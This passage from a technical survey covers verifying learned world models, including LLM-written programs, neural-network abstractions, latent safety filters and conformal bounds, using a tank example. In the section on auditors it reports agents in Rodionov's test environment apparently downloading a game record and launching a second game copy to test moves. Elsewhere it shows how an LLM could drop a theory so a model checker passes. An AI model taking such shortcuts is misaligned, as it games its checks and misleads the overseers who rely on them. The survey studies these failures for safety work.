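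### Programs written on demand

In 2023 Lionel Wong and colleagues suggested that people understand language by translating sentences into symbolic mental models. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the symbolic model too. The language model first translates the observations and questions into code that refers to functions not yet defined. It then lists relevant background facts, draws a graph of which variables depend on which, and writes a probabilistic program that defines the missing functions. An ordinary sampling algorithm then calculates the answers. If an operator noted that the valve's cover had been loose since Tuesday, such a system could add the cover to the tank's program.

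The team tested the method on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. Some stories included details that other participants had made up, such as injuries. The programs' answers matched human judgments better than the answers that the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave directly or after reasoning in words. They generally matched human judgments about as closely as two groups of people matched each other.

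A safety case needs the program to match how the tank behaves, even though matching people's judgments is a reasonable goal in cognitive science. The method keeps the first program that runs and returns an answer, without comparing the program's numbers with measurements. If the language model had written 0.03 instead of 0.30 for the drifting sensor, the program would still run, but it would put the risk of a fast fill at 0.0030.

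### Testing and repairing the code

Recorded data can expose some of these errors. WorldCoder (2024) writes a Python program from an agent's experience and revises it when its predictions don't match that experience. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and Merler, 2024) introduced GIF-MCTS, which searches a tree of possible programs by generating, improving and fixing code. On a benchmark of 18 environments, each with a written description and recorded trajectories, GIF-MCTS did better than every method in the paper's comparison.

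Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used a similar loop for ten two-player games, four of which they invented so that the language model could not have seen them. For each game, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in words and the records of five matches. It wrote functions for the legal moves, the next state, the rewards and what each player can see. The system turned every recorded move into tests of these functions and sent the error message from a failed test back to the language model, which repaired the code. The system kept many versions of the code and favoured those that passed more tests or had been repaired fewer times. The loop ended when a version passed every test or the budget ran out.

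For the five games without hidden information, the programs were also accurate on new games, and an agent that planned with the programs played about as well as one that planned with the true rules. Games with hidden cards were harder. In Hand of War, one of the invented games, the programs passed every test from the recorded games but got 1.9% of new transitions wrong. If these errors were independent, a 24-step simulation would have a 36% chance of containing at least one. In gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, the programs got fewer than 80% of new transitions right even after 500 calls to the language model.

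The share of correct predictions is also a poor measure of how well a program predicts rare accidents. A program in which the tank never overflows would correctly predict the outcome of 99.4% of fast fills on average.

### Code that fits the records but not the mechanism

A program can reproduce every record without modeling what caused it. Suppose the tank overflowed once, on fill 312. The language model could add the line "if this is fill 312, overflow", and the program would match the whole log even if it contained nothing about valves or sensors.

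A prior that favours short programs discourages this. If the valve is normal, an overflow on a fast fill has a probability of 0.001, so an exception that predicts it makes the records about 1,000 times more probable. Under a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$, that gain offsets about ten bits of extra code. An exception that takes 100 bits to write would make the program about $2^{90}$ times less probable than the same program without it.

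Coding agents can apply a rough version of this rule. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules players must discover by acting. The agent writes its current theory of the game as a Python program, then replays its past moves in the program to check that the predicted frames match the recorded ones. A controller repeatedly prompts it to replace special cases with general rules. With GPT-5.5, the agent completely solved 15 of the 25 public games.

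Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compares four versions of the design to find out which parts mattered. The first was only required to keep a description in words, although it could still run code. The second added a program, the third also added prompts to simplify it, and the fourth also added tools and instructions for checking it against the records. The scores below combine the levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to first-time human players.

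| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings, but the version with simplification and checking scored highest in all four. Some of the gaps are small, and each version played each game only once per setting. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both the checked version and the words-only version completed every public level. The public games are the benchmark's easier set, and the model was released after them, so it may have seen them in training. Even so, a strong agent may not need a written program to act well. A verifier cannot use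 a description in words as a premise, which is the better reason to require a program.

Rodionov also points out that a successful replay shows only that the program is consistent with the recorded moves. The evidence still needed is often about things the records don't contain.

**Hidden state.** For games in which players never see each other's cards, Lehrach and colleagues have the language model write a second function, which proposes a hidden history that could explain what one player saw. The tests check that this history would produce the same observations. In a bargaining game, the functions passed every test from the recorded games but only 67% of the tests from new ones. The tests also don't check how probable a history is, only whether it is possible. In the tank example, a function that attributed every overflow to a drifting sensor would pass, because drift can cause an overflow.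 But after one overflow on a fast fill, the correct probability that the sensor is drifting is 0.53.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) scores programs by likelihood instead. Its system, Pinductor, draws many possible hidden states from a candidate program, moves each one forward using the recorded actions, and gives more weight to those whose predicted observations are close to the real ones. The researchers tested it on grid mazes, a block-stacking game and Minesweeper, giving it ten recorded runs per task to start from. It performed about as well as a method that could see the hidden states, and needed up to 330 times less interaction than the neural world model DreamerV3. But the researchers still supplied the list of state variables. Performance also fell as they withheld information about what the environment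 meant, so the method may be least reliable for unfamiliar hazards.

**Noisy perception.** The program needs symbols as input, which another component has to extract from raw data. The Atari system PoE-World receives a list of objects from a detector so unreliable that its developers had to patch it separately for each of the two games they tested. For the tank, the records contain the sensor's readings, not the actual water level. If the readings between fills fall by three millimetres a day, a program with a slow leak can match them as well as one with a drifting sensor, so an exact replay doesn't show which program is right. The difference matters because a leak makes an overflow less likely and drift makes it more likely.

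**Randomness.** According to *CASSANDRA* (2026), WorldCoder assumes that the environment is deterministic. Lehrach and colleagues put all randomness into the moves of an extra player called "chance". Their tests cover states, observations, rewards and legal moves, so a program with the wrong probability for a card could still pass. The rules of a card game determine that probability, but someone has to estimate the 0.30 for a drifting sensor from data or expert knowledge.

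### Keeping several programs

Suppose a new tank has had ten fast fills without an overflow, and the language model has written four programs.

| Program | Risk of a fast fill | Probability of the ten records |
|---|---|---|
| Tank never overflows | 0 | 1 |
| Normal valve | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Sticking valve | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Drifting sensor | 0.30 | 0.03 |

A loop that keeps only the best-fitting program would choose the first program and put the risk of every future fill at zero. Ten records are too few to justify that choice, since two of the other programs fit almost as well. To approximate a posterior, the system would keep all four programs and weight each by its prior and its fit. With equal priors, the weighted average risk of the next fast fill is 0.0091. About a third of that comes from the drifting-sensor program, which has only 1% of the weight.

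This posterior covers only the programs that the language model wrote, so a theory it never wrote has a weight of zero. Duplicate programs cause another error. Suppose the language model had written the normal-valve program from the original table ten times, with different variable names, and each copy had received a weight of 0.90 before rescaling. The predicted risk of a fast fill would then fall from 0.0057 to 0.0015. To prevent this, the system has to merge programs that behave identically. This is easy for the tank, but no algorithm can do it for all programs.

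Pinductor looks for situations in which rival programs predict different next states and gives these to the language model for the next round of repairs. At the end, it picks one program at random from those whose scores are within one standard deviation of the best. This avoids relying on tiny differences in score, but the agent then plans with a single program. The scores also depend on how strictly Six and colleagues chose to penalize inexact predictions, so they are not ordinary likelihoods. For two deterministic programs, doubling the penalty would turn odds of 10 to 1 into 100 to 1 on the same data.

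PoE-World also uses weighted programs, but in a different way. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small programs, called experts, that each describe one rule, such as that touching a skull kills the player. The system adds some noise to each expert's prediction and multiplies the results:

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid \text{history})\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(o_{t+1}\mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

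Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, and $\theta_i$ is the weight of expert $i$. An expert that makes no prediction about an object assigns equal probability to all outcomes for that object, so it has no effect on the combined prediction for it. The system chooses the weights that make the recorded observations most probable and then removes experts with very low weights.

PoE-World learned models of Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames. In Pong, where scores run from -21 to 21, it averaged -12.3, against -17.0 for WorldCoder and -20.7 for random play. A conventional learning algorithm reached 17.0, but only after 20 million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World was the only method to score any points, although it succeeded in only five of nine attempts. It predicted the next observation exactly in 31% of random test frames from that game, against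 10% for WorldCoder.

Unlike a posterior, which is a set of rival theories, a product of experts is a single theory assembled from parts. If the tank's three original theories were experts, with their posterior weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 as exponents, the product would give a fast fill a risk of 0.0014, a quarter of the correct average. A cautious guardrail also needs the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts, which a single product can't provide because it contains no separate theories to compare. A system could get the benefits of both by building several complete products and weighting them as rival theories.

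Some developers still prefer a single program. *Mind-Studio* (2026) uses one for Atari games in which several rules can apply at once, so that the code can explicitly specify which rule takes priority.

### Generated models in a model checker

Most of these systems use the program for planning, but some researchers have passed generated models to formal tools. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes several cases. In one, a language model writes a finite-state model with actions and probabilities, and the model checker Storm calculates the best policy for a given requirement. Others use the checkers NuSMV and Afra. In PAT-Agent, a language model writes a formal model for the checker PAT. If this formal model violates the user's requirements, the system uses the counterexample to revise the code.

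That last step is appropriate when the model is a design, which an engineer is free to change until it meets the requirements, but it is dangerous when the model describes the world. Suppose the plant allows a risk of at most 0.06 for a day of fast fills. The tank's program gives 0.066, so it fails. If the language model deleted the drifting sensor from the program and rescaled the other weights, the calculated risk would drop to 0.056 and the program would pass, although the tank would be as dangerous as before. A counterexample should lead to a change in the controller or to a new measurement, and the tank's model should change only in response to evidence about the tank.

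*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes a loop close to what guaranteed-safe AI would need, though it reports no results. A language model would write world models in PRISM, a language for probabilistic model checking, and a checker such as Storm would return counterexamples and inconsistencies. The paper also suggests rewarding the language model during training when its programs pass. This would help teach it to write consistent code, but if passing included meeting the safety specification, training would favour world models in which everything is safe.

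The review also covers a system in which the language model writes both the world model and the property to check. The same mistake could then affect both. If the language model failed to account for errors in the level sensor, it might write a program that omits sensor drift and a specification that limits the sensor's reading instead of the water level. The checker would find no conflict between them. *VeriPlan* (2025), which checks plans rather than world models, leaves more to the user, who decides which rules the plan must obey and sees a list of the rules the plan breaks.

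A model checker also does not check whether the program's content is correct. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limitation in planning algorithms, which work on a generated game immediately, but only if its rules are correct.

### How much an auditor can review

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes code world models as artifacts that can be "inspected, replayed, and verified independently" of the language model. Replaying them is easy, but the usefulness of inspecting them depends on the program's length and what the reader already knows.

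WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues could identify serious errors in it. The program let the player fly around the map and included bullets, which do not exist in the game. But they knew the game, and an auditor who had never seen it would have had no reason to doubt the bullets.

PoE-World's more accurate program for the same game had over 4,000 lines. If a program of that length contains 20 errors and an auditor has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all 20 is about 12%. Splitting the code into small experts makes each part easier to read, but the prediction depends on how they combine. If two experts each give an overflow a probability of 0.30 and both have a weight of 1, their normalized product gives it a probability of about 0.16. That number does not appear in the code, and an auditor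 who had approved both experts would not expect it.

Auditors also have to consider that the agent writing a world model may take shortcuts. In early versions of Rodionov's test environment, one agent appears to have downloaded a record of the game it was playing, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves. Rodionov discarded these results and closed the gaps. An agent writing a world model of a plant might similarly find an easier way to pass the tests than describing the plant, so it must not have access to the tests or the records.

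Tools can reveal some errors that readers miss. A tutorial on Storm, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), recommends simulating and visualizing a model before checking it. Simulation would expose the misplaced `choose` line. In 1,000 simulated days of fast fills, the correct program produces about ten days with around seven overflows each, because the sensor drifts on those days. The incorrect program almost never produces a day with more than two. An engineer who knows that a faulty sensor stays faulty would see that something was wrong.

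A program also lets an auditor work out which lines to check first. Doubling either the weight of the drifting sensor or its chance of an overflow would raise the risk of a fast fill by about half, while doubling the chance of an overflow with a normal valve would raise it by only 16%. An auditor with little time should therefore start with the sensor. But this method ranks only the assumptions in the program, so it can't flag the missing drain.

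### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's guaranteed-safe AI programme now depends on this division of labour between AI authors and human auditors. It had planned to fund a team to develop specialized AI systems that could use its modelling and verification tools, but Dalrymple stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), he explains that each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive by default, and that he would probably not have selected any applicant.

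According to Ammann's 2026 thesis, £18 million went to a larger and faster effort on the tools. Ammann writes that the programme also changed because international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper had become less likely. It therefore turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

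The game results partly support the bet on general-purpose models. In Rodionov's comparison, every version of the agent scored higher with the newer model and with more reasoning effort, although nobody had trained those models specifically to write world models. But each game gives quick, exact feedback on a wrong rule, whereas a plant whose sensor drifts once in several years gives very little. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because software is closer to the games in this respect, and engineers can read the code that a model has to describe.

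Ammann wants AI tools that help human auditors by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee a much larger group of AI agents. The tools would store models as structured objects, which AI agents can search and change more efficiently than text files. People would then read the models through display software, and would have to trust that software to show everything that matters.

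The planned database would accept a theorem only with a proof, so every stored theorem would be true if the proof checker and its axioms are sound. For the tank, the axioms include the list of theories and their probabilities. The checker could confirm that a day of fast fills has a risk of 0.066 when the program includes the drifting sensor and 0.056 when it doesn't, but it couldn't confirm which program describes the tank. Ammann's list of open questions includes how much AI agents can help, because that depends on how aligned and reliable they are. An agent asked to look for hidden assumptions might well suggest that the drain can clog. But if the agent's language model had also written the program and left the drain out, its review would be weaker evidence than one by an engineer who had seen the plant.

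## Replacing a neural model with one that has proven error bounds

A verifier can also keep the neural network and build a simpler model of it, called an abstraction. If the abstraction allows everything the network can predict, any limit on risk that holds for the abstraction also holds for the network. This approach suits networks that predict how a physical quantity, such as a water level, changes from one step to the next.

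### From a network to an interval Markov model

*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) divides the state space into regions and bounds the network's predictions over each region. It then turns these bounds into an interval Markov model and calculates the worst case.

Suppose a network predicts the tank's level at the end of each fast fill from its level at the end of the previous one. The model adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres to each prediction, and the tank overflows at 2 metres. The verifier divides the levels into three regions: normal (below 1.75 metres), high (1.75 to 2 metres) and overflow.

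The verifier then needs the lowest and highest predictions for each region. Finding them exactly can be as hard as verifying the network, so Adams and colleagues bound the network's output between two linear functions. For example, if $x$ is between $-1$ and 1, the output of a ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, is never below 0 or above $(x+1)/2$. Combining such limits layer by layer gives linear limits for the whole network. Over a box, a linear function reaches its extremes at the corners, so the verifier only has to check the corners. Suppose the predictions lie between 1.69 and 1.74 metres starting from a normal level, and between 1.74 and 1.795 metres starting from a high one.

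Given the noise, each of these limits corresponds to a probability of overflow. If the prediction is 1.795 metres, the brim is 2.05 standard deviations away and the probability is 0.02. If it is 1.69 metres, the brim is 3.1 standard deviations away and the probability is 0.001. The same calculation gives the other ranges.

| Level before the fill | Normal afterwards | High afterwards | Overflow |
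|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.54 to 0.73 | 0.27 to 0.46 | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| High | 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.65 | 0.005 to 0.020 |

Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest possible probability of an overflow in the next $k$ fast fills, starting from region $s$. Then

$$V_k(s)=\max_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{k-1}(s')$$

where $p$ can be any distribution that the ranges for $s$ allow. $V$ is always 1 in the overflow region, and $V_0$ is 0 in the other two. The simplest calculation applies the full overflow range, 0.001 to 0.02, to normal and high levels alike. The worst case over 24 fills is then $1-0.98^{24}\approx0.38$. With the separate ranges in the table, the worst case for a tank that starts at a normal level is 0.27, because the ranges do not allow the level to be high before every fill.

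Smaller regions give tighter bounds, but the number of regions grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 100 regions for one variable and 10 billion for five. Adams and colleagues therefore start with large regions and repeatedly split those that contribute most to the uncertainty. They also let the controller choose among several actions, which makes the abstraction an interval Markov decision process. The verifier can then search for the controller with the best guarantee.

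On a laptop processor, the computation for a system with two variables took 65 seconds and used 1,500 regions. For a car with three variables that had to overtake an obstacle, it took 36 minutes and used about 10,000 regions, a fifth of what a uniform grid at the finest resolution would have needed. The largest system, which had five variables and networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, took about two hours and 15,000 regions. For much of the state space, Adams and colleagues could guarantee either that the controller would almost always succeed or that it would almost never succeed.

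Five variables may be enough for a tank or a simple vehicle, but a predictor that answers questions in natural language has no comparable state space to divide. Even 100 true-or-false statements have about $10^{30}$ combinations, and there is no obvious way to group them so that nearby combinations carry similar risks.

### A bound on the network is not a bound on the world

The guarantee applies to the process Adams and colleagues define, which is the network's predictions plus Gaussian noise. If the network is wrong about the tank, the guarantee may be wrong too. Suppose the highest average level after a fast fill is really 1.85 metres instead of 1.795. The chance of an overflow could then be as high as 0.067 per fill, and the simple worst case for the day would be 0.81 instead of 0.38. Dividing the state space more finely would not reveal this 5.5-centimetre error.

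A proven limit on the network's error would solve this problem. If engineers knew that every prediction was within 5.5 centimetres of the true average, they could widen each range by that amount. The worst case would then apply to the real tank, provided the noise model was also right.

### Certifying Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network is one attempt to account for a model's uncertainty. It has a distribution over weights, so its predictions can be less certain where data are scarce. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) bound the probability that such a model assigns to reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region. They divide the state space into regions and work backwards from the goal, as in the tank calculation, but average over the weights at each step.

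Their main test used a simulated object that had to move around obstacles. Its state had four variables, two for position and two for velocity, and the network had one hidden layer of 50 units. Certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 processor cores. For controllers trained in the usual way, the guaranteed probability of success averaged 0.19 to 0.21 across the state space, although about 80% of simulated runs succeeded. When the team chose the controller's actions to maximize the guarantee, the average rose to between 0.60 and 0.79, and 94% to 100% of simulated runs succeeded. An earlier version of the work, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), claims that certification works for problems with more than ten dimensions.

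These guarantees hold only for the approximation of the posterior that the team used. In one comparison, the guarantee for a trained controller averaged 0.40 with variational inference, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the posterior, but 0.21 with a slower sampling method. Wicker and colleagues attribute the difference to variational inference's tendency to underestimate uncertainty. Its estimate here was five to ten times lower than the sampling method's. A strong guarantee can therefore result from an overconfident posterior, so calibration tests are necessary even when the proof is correct.

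The guarantee also depends on how much computation goes into the proof. The average guarantee fell from 0.811 to 0.621 when the network's depth increased from one layer to three, although the networks fitted the data about equally well. Taking more samples of the weights raised the three-layer average to 0.867 but made the calculation take 1.5 times as long.

### Weights are not theories

A posterior over weights is also weaker than a posterior over theories. Each setting of the weights gives a rule for predicting the next state, so it is a theory in a narrow sense. One setting might reproduce the drifting-sensor row of the tank's table by predicting frequent overflows. But that setting would not identify the sensor as the cause, so an engineer could not tell from it that recalibrating the sensor would help. The prior over weights concerns their sizes, whereas Bengio's prior concerns the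 length of an explanation.

The certification method also differs by drawing new weights at every step, which Wicker and colleagues note is common in the literature. For the tank, this mistake gave a risk of 0.128 instead of 0.066 for a day of fast fills.

The same mistake can also hide danger, as it did for the two tanks above one basin. A verifier could avoid it by holding each sampled setting of the weights fixed for the whole day, but it would then have to repeat the calculation for every setting.

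### Bounds that reach the real system

Gaussian processes can provide a limit on the error itself, under an assumption about how smooth the real system is. A Gaussian process fitted to data returns a mean prediction $\mu(x)$ for each state $x$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is typically larger further from the data. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, use a bound for data without noise. In its simplest form, if $f(x)$ is the true next state,

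$$|\mu(x)-f(x)|\le B\,\sigma(x)$$

The constant $B$ limits how complicated the true function can be, as measured by a norm that depends on the Gaussian process. For example, if $\sigma(x)$ is 0.01 metres and $B$ is 5, the prediction is within 0.05 metres of the true level. The verifier can add this margin to every prediction before working out which regions the tank could reach next.

This bound concerns the real system rather than a network's arithmetic. But the chosen value of $B$ could be too low, which is a form of misspecification. If the correct value were 10, the error could reach 0.10 metres and the proof would no longer apply. Reed and colleagues suggest deriving $B$ from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the next state can change as the current state changes. Engineers might get such a limit for the tank from its pipes and pumps, but not from the data alone.

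Other methods estimate the ranges from observed transitions, without the network. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), for example, uses confidence intervals. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) reduces the number of probabilities to estimate by treating each variable separately. Four variables with 20 intervals each give 160,000 possible next regions, but this method only has to estimate probabilities for 80 intervals. In tests on systems with up to four dimensions, the guaranteed probability of success was up to 25 percentage points higher than with a leading method that does not separate the variables, and the abstraction took up to 23 times less memory.

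This method also needs known Lipschitz bounds, and it assumes that the variables' next values are independent given the current state. That assumption would fail for two tanks with sensors from the same faulty batch, unless the state recorded the fault.

In 2022 and 2023, Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez trained networks to learn a compressed model that a model checker can analyse, together with an estimate of how far it differs from the environment. Delgrange's *Foundation World Models* acknowledges that current estimates of this kind are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state. As with the graph samplers, the average error can be small even when an individual error is dangerous.

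### What "safe" means in a latent space

Many robots' world models receive camera images instead of a list of physical variables. An encoder compresses each image into a vector of numbers, called a latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A safety specification must then define which latent states are unsafe, even though the individual numbers have no agreed meaning.

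One solution is to train a classifier on examples. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses such a classifier to define failure, and trains a filter to keep the robot out of latent states from which failure is unavoidable. Computing the exact set of these states was intractable, because one of the latent states consisted of 544 numbers. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user provides an image of a situation to avoid, and the filter treats sufficiently similar latent states as failures. Both methods help users specify hazards that are hard to describe in equations, but neither proves that the labelled region contains every real hazard.

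A guarantee needs a stricter definition, under which a latent state is safe only if no unsafe physical state has the same encoding. Suppose a camera image shows the water level and a crack in the tank's wall, but the encoder keeps only the level. A sound tank and a cracked one at the same water level then have the same latent state, so that state is not safe, even if most tanks with that encoding are sound.

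A latent model can predict accurately and still miss hazards. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) constructs a system in which the model predicts every latent state exactly, yet a hidden variable makes some of the real trajectories unsafe. The safe and unsafe trajectories produce identical latent states and actions, so a monitor that sees only those cannot distinguish them. The remedy is to change what information the encoder keeps. Experiments in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) confirm that policies can become unsafe when the latent state omits a feature that matters for safety. Hazards missing from the training data are a further danger. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), filters can underestimate risk in unfamiliar situations and fail to prevent even the kinds of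 failure they were trained on.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how much safety information an encoder can lose. A planner steered a simulated ball through a maze with a block in a random position. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder discarded it. They tested a filter using this encoder on 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same action dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter never distinguished the two scenes, and in 116 pairs it accepted the action in both.

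The team set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of all hazards. The filter with the world model's encoder met this target overall but accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block and refused 30% of safe actions. A filter with its own encoder, trained only on safety labels, accepted 3% of the block hazards and refused 16% of safe actions. It also let the ball reach 72% of the reachable goals, compared with 39% for the first filter. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training changed little. These results come from one maze and one world model, but they are a reason to give the verifier its own encoder instead of reusing the planner's.

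### A proof in latent space

Reed and colleagues prove that results in a latent space apply to the original system. They restrict the encoder to a class of convex functions, which makes it easier to work out where it maps whole regions. A latent state counts as unsafe if any unsafe physical state might map to it, and as part of the goal only if every physical state that maps to it is in the goal. Several physical states can share one latent state, so their Gaussian process predicts a set of next latent states instead of a single one. They check that every path through the resulting regions reaches the goal safely.

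The largest example was a simulated robot controlled by a neural network, with 26 state variables, including 24 distance readings from a laser-type sensor. The encoder reduced the 26 variables to two, and building the abstraction took about an hour and 45 minutes. The team could guarantee success from 48% of the latent space by volume, with at least 99.99% confidence in the mapping of regions. The guarantee also depends on the smoothness assumptions and on having enough data to learn the Gaussian process's kernel.

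The 26 variables overstate the difficulty, because in a fixed room the robot's position determines the distance readings. A second example had six variables, all functions of three. The latent method verified the whole space in about half an hour, while an ordinary abstraction of the six variables ran for 51 minutes and could guarantee reaching the goal only from states already in the goal. The method is therefore most promising where many measurements reflect a few underlying quantities, and a chemical plant with 26 independently varying tanks would be a much harder test.

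### The proposal for foundation world models

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes an agent that would combine learned abstractions, formal verification and programs written by language models. The agent would keep one model, with estimates of its reliability, across many tasks. A verifier would run throughout learning and could reject a policy change or direct the agent to collect more data if the safety margin became too small.

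Delgrange gives the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training in the main corridor, it finds a rarely used shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the training data contain no forklifts there. The verifier would have to mark the route as uncertified until the robot had better evidence.

| Part of the proposal | What exists | What is missing |
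|---|---|---|
| Rewards derived from a formal specification | Logics from which an agent can provably learn efficiently | Their use together with a learned abstraction |
| Verification during learning | Filters that block unsafe actions, and neural networks that serve as certificates | Methods for large, open environments without a known model |
| A reliability estimate for each abstraction | Learned models with a measured error | Estimates that stay valid as the agent's behaviour changes |
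| World models written when the agent meets something new | Language models that write programs, and model checkers such as Storm | A loop that handles inconsistent programs and slow checks |

Neural certificates work best where an exact model already exists. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) trains networks as certificates for computer hardware and tests the method on 194 standard problems. A hardware design specifies exactly how the circuit moves from one state to the next, so a proof about the design needs no learned model. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) presents such certificates as an alternative to abstraction because they apply directly to the original model, without a finite graph of regions. But if that model is learned, its error still has to be bounded separately.

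Safe policy improvement is the nearest existing counterpart to Bengio's cautious set. It keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if the policy is an improvement under all of those models. It has worked mainly with small, finite sets of states and needs a lot of data. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke extended the theory to deep networks in 2026, but according to the proposal, there is still no practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

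## Conformal and PAC guarantees around a learned model

If engineers cannot derive a limit on a network's error from physics, they can measure the error on new cases from the real system. Conformal prediction turns these measurements into a margin around each prediction. PAC ("probably approximately correct") methods use real data to bound an error rate or a transition probability with a stated confidence. Neither approach requires changing or analysing the network, so both work for a predictor of any size.

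### Split conformal prediction

The network predicts the tank's level at the end of each fast fill. The engineers train it on some of the records and keep 99 other fills for calibration. This division of the data gives split conformal prediction its name, and the method then has three steps.

1. Give each of the 99 fills a score, such as the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual level.
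2. Sort the scores. For $K$ cases and an error rate of $\delta$, take the score whose rank from the bottom is $(K+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up. With 99 cases and an error rate of 5%, this is the 95th smallest.
3. Widen each new prediction by that score in both directions. If the score is 0.20 metres, a prediction of 1.70 metres becomes a range from 1.50 to 1.90 metres.

The range contains the actual level with a probability of at least 95% if the new fill's unknown score and the other 99 scores are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99 exactly when its rank is 95 or less, which has a probability of 95/100.

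The proof requires no assumptions about the network. A bad network has large errors, so its ranges are wide, but they still contain the actual level 95% of the time. The proof also does not require the fills to be independent. Fills from one tank are exchangeable even if nobody knows whether its valve sticks, as long as the valve's condition stays the same.

Small error rates need a lot of data. The margin is infinite if the calculated rank is larger than $K$, so $K$ must be at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ for the margin to be finite. An error rate of 5% needs at least 19 cases, and one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999, which is about 14 months of fills.

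The cases should also come from the real system. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) applies the same rule to runs simulated from a distribution over a robot's unknown parameters, so its guarantee is only as good as that distribution. At the plant, someone has to measure the actual level with a dipstick, because a margin calculated from the level sensor's readings would cover the network's disagreement with the sensor but not the sensor's own error.

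### What the guarantee averages over

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new fills. But the plant calibrates only once, and an unlucky set of 99 fills would leave it using too small a margin on every later fill. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, gives the distribution of the coverage once the calibration set is fixed. For 99 fills, it is a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5. The mean is 0.95, but about one calibration set in 40 gives a coverage below 0.90.

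An engineer can guard against this by choosing a higher rank. With 99 cases, the 98th smallest score gives at least 95% coverage for 96% of calibration sets. Lindemann and colleagues also give a simpler correction based on Hoeffding's inequality, but it needs about 640 cases to give a finite margin at 95% confidence.

The guarantee also averages over different kinds of fill. Suppose 90% of fills are slow and the ranges always contain the actual level, while the other 10% are fast and the ranges contain it only half the time. The overall coverage is still 95%. According to Lindemann and colleagues, no method can guarantee coverage for each input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. Here there are only two speeds, so the engineers can calibrate each separately. For continuous inputs, they can divide each error by a second network's estimate of its size. This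 makes the ranges wider where predictions are harder, but the guarantee is still an average.

Rare events with a yes-or-no outcome are a worse fit. A predictor that always answered "no overflow" would easily meet a 95% target. Engineers also can't score the error in a predicted risk of 0.0057, because they observe only whether the tank overflowed, not its true probability of overflowing. They could calibrate on overflows alone, setting an alarm threshold that misses at most 5% of them. But they would need at least 19 overflows, which would take about 3,300 fast fills on average, and the plant would have to let those overflows happen.

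### From one fill to a whole day

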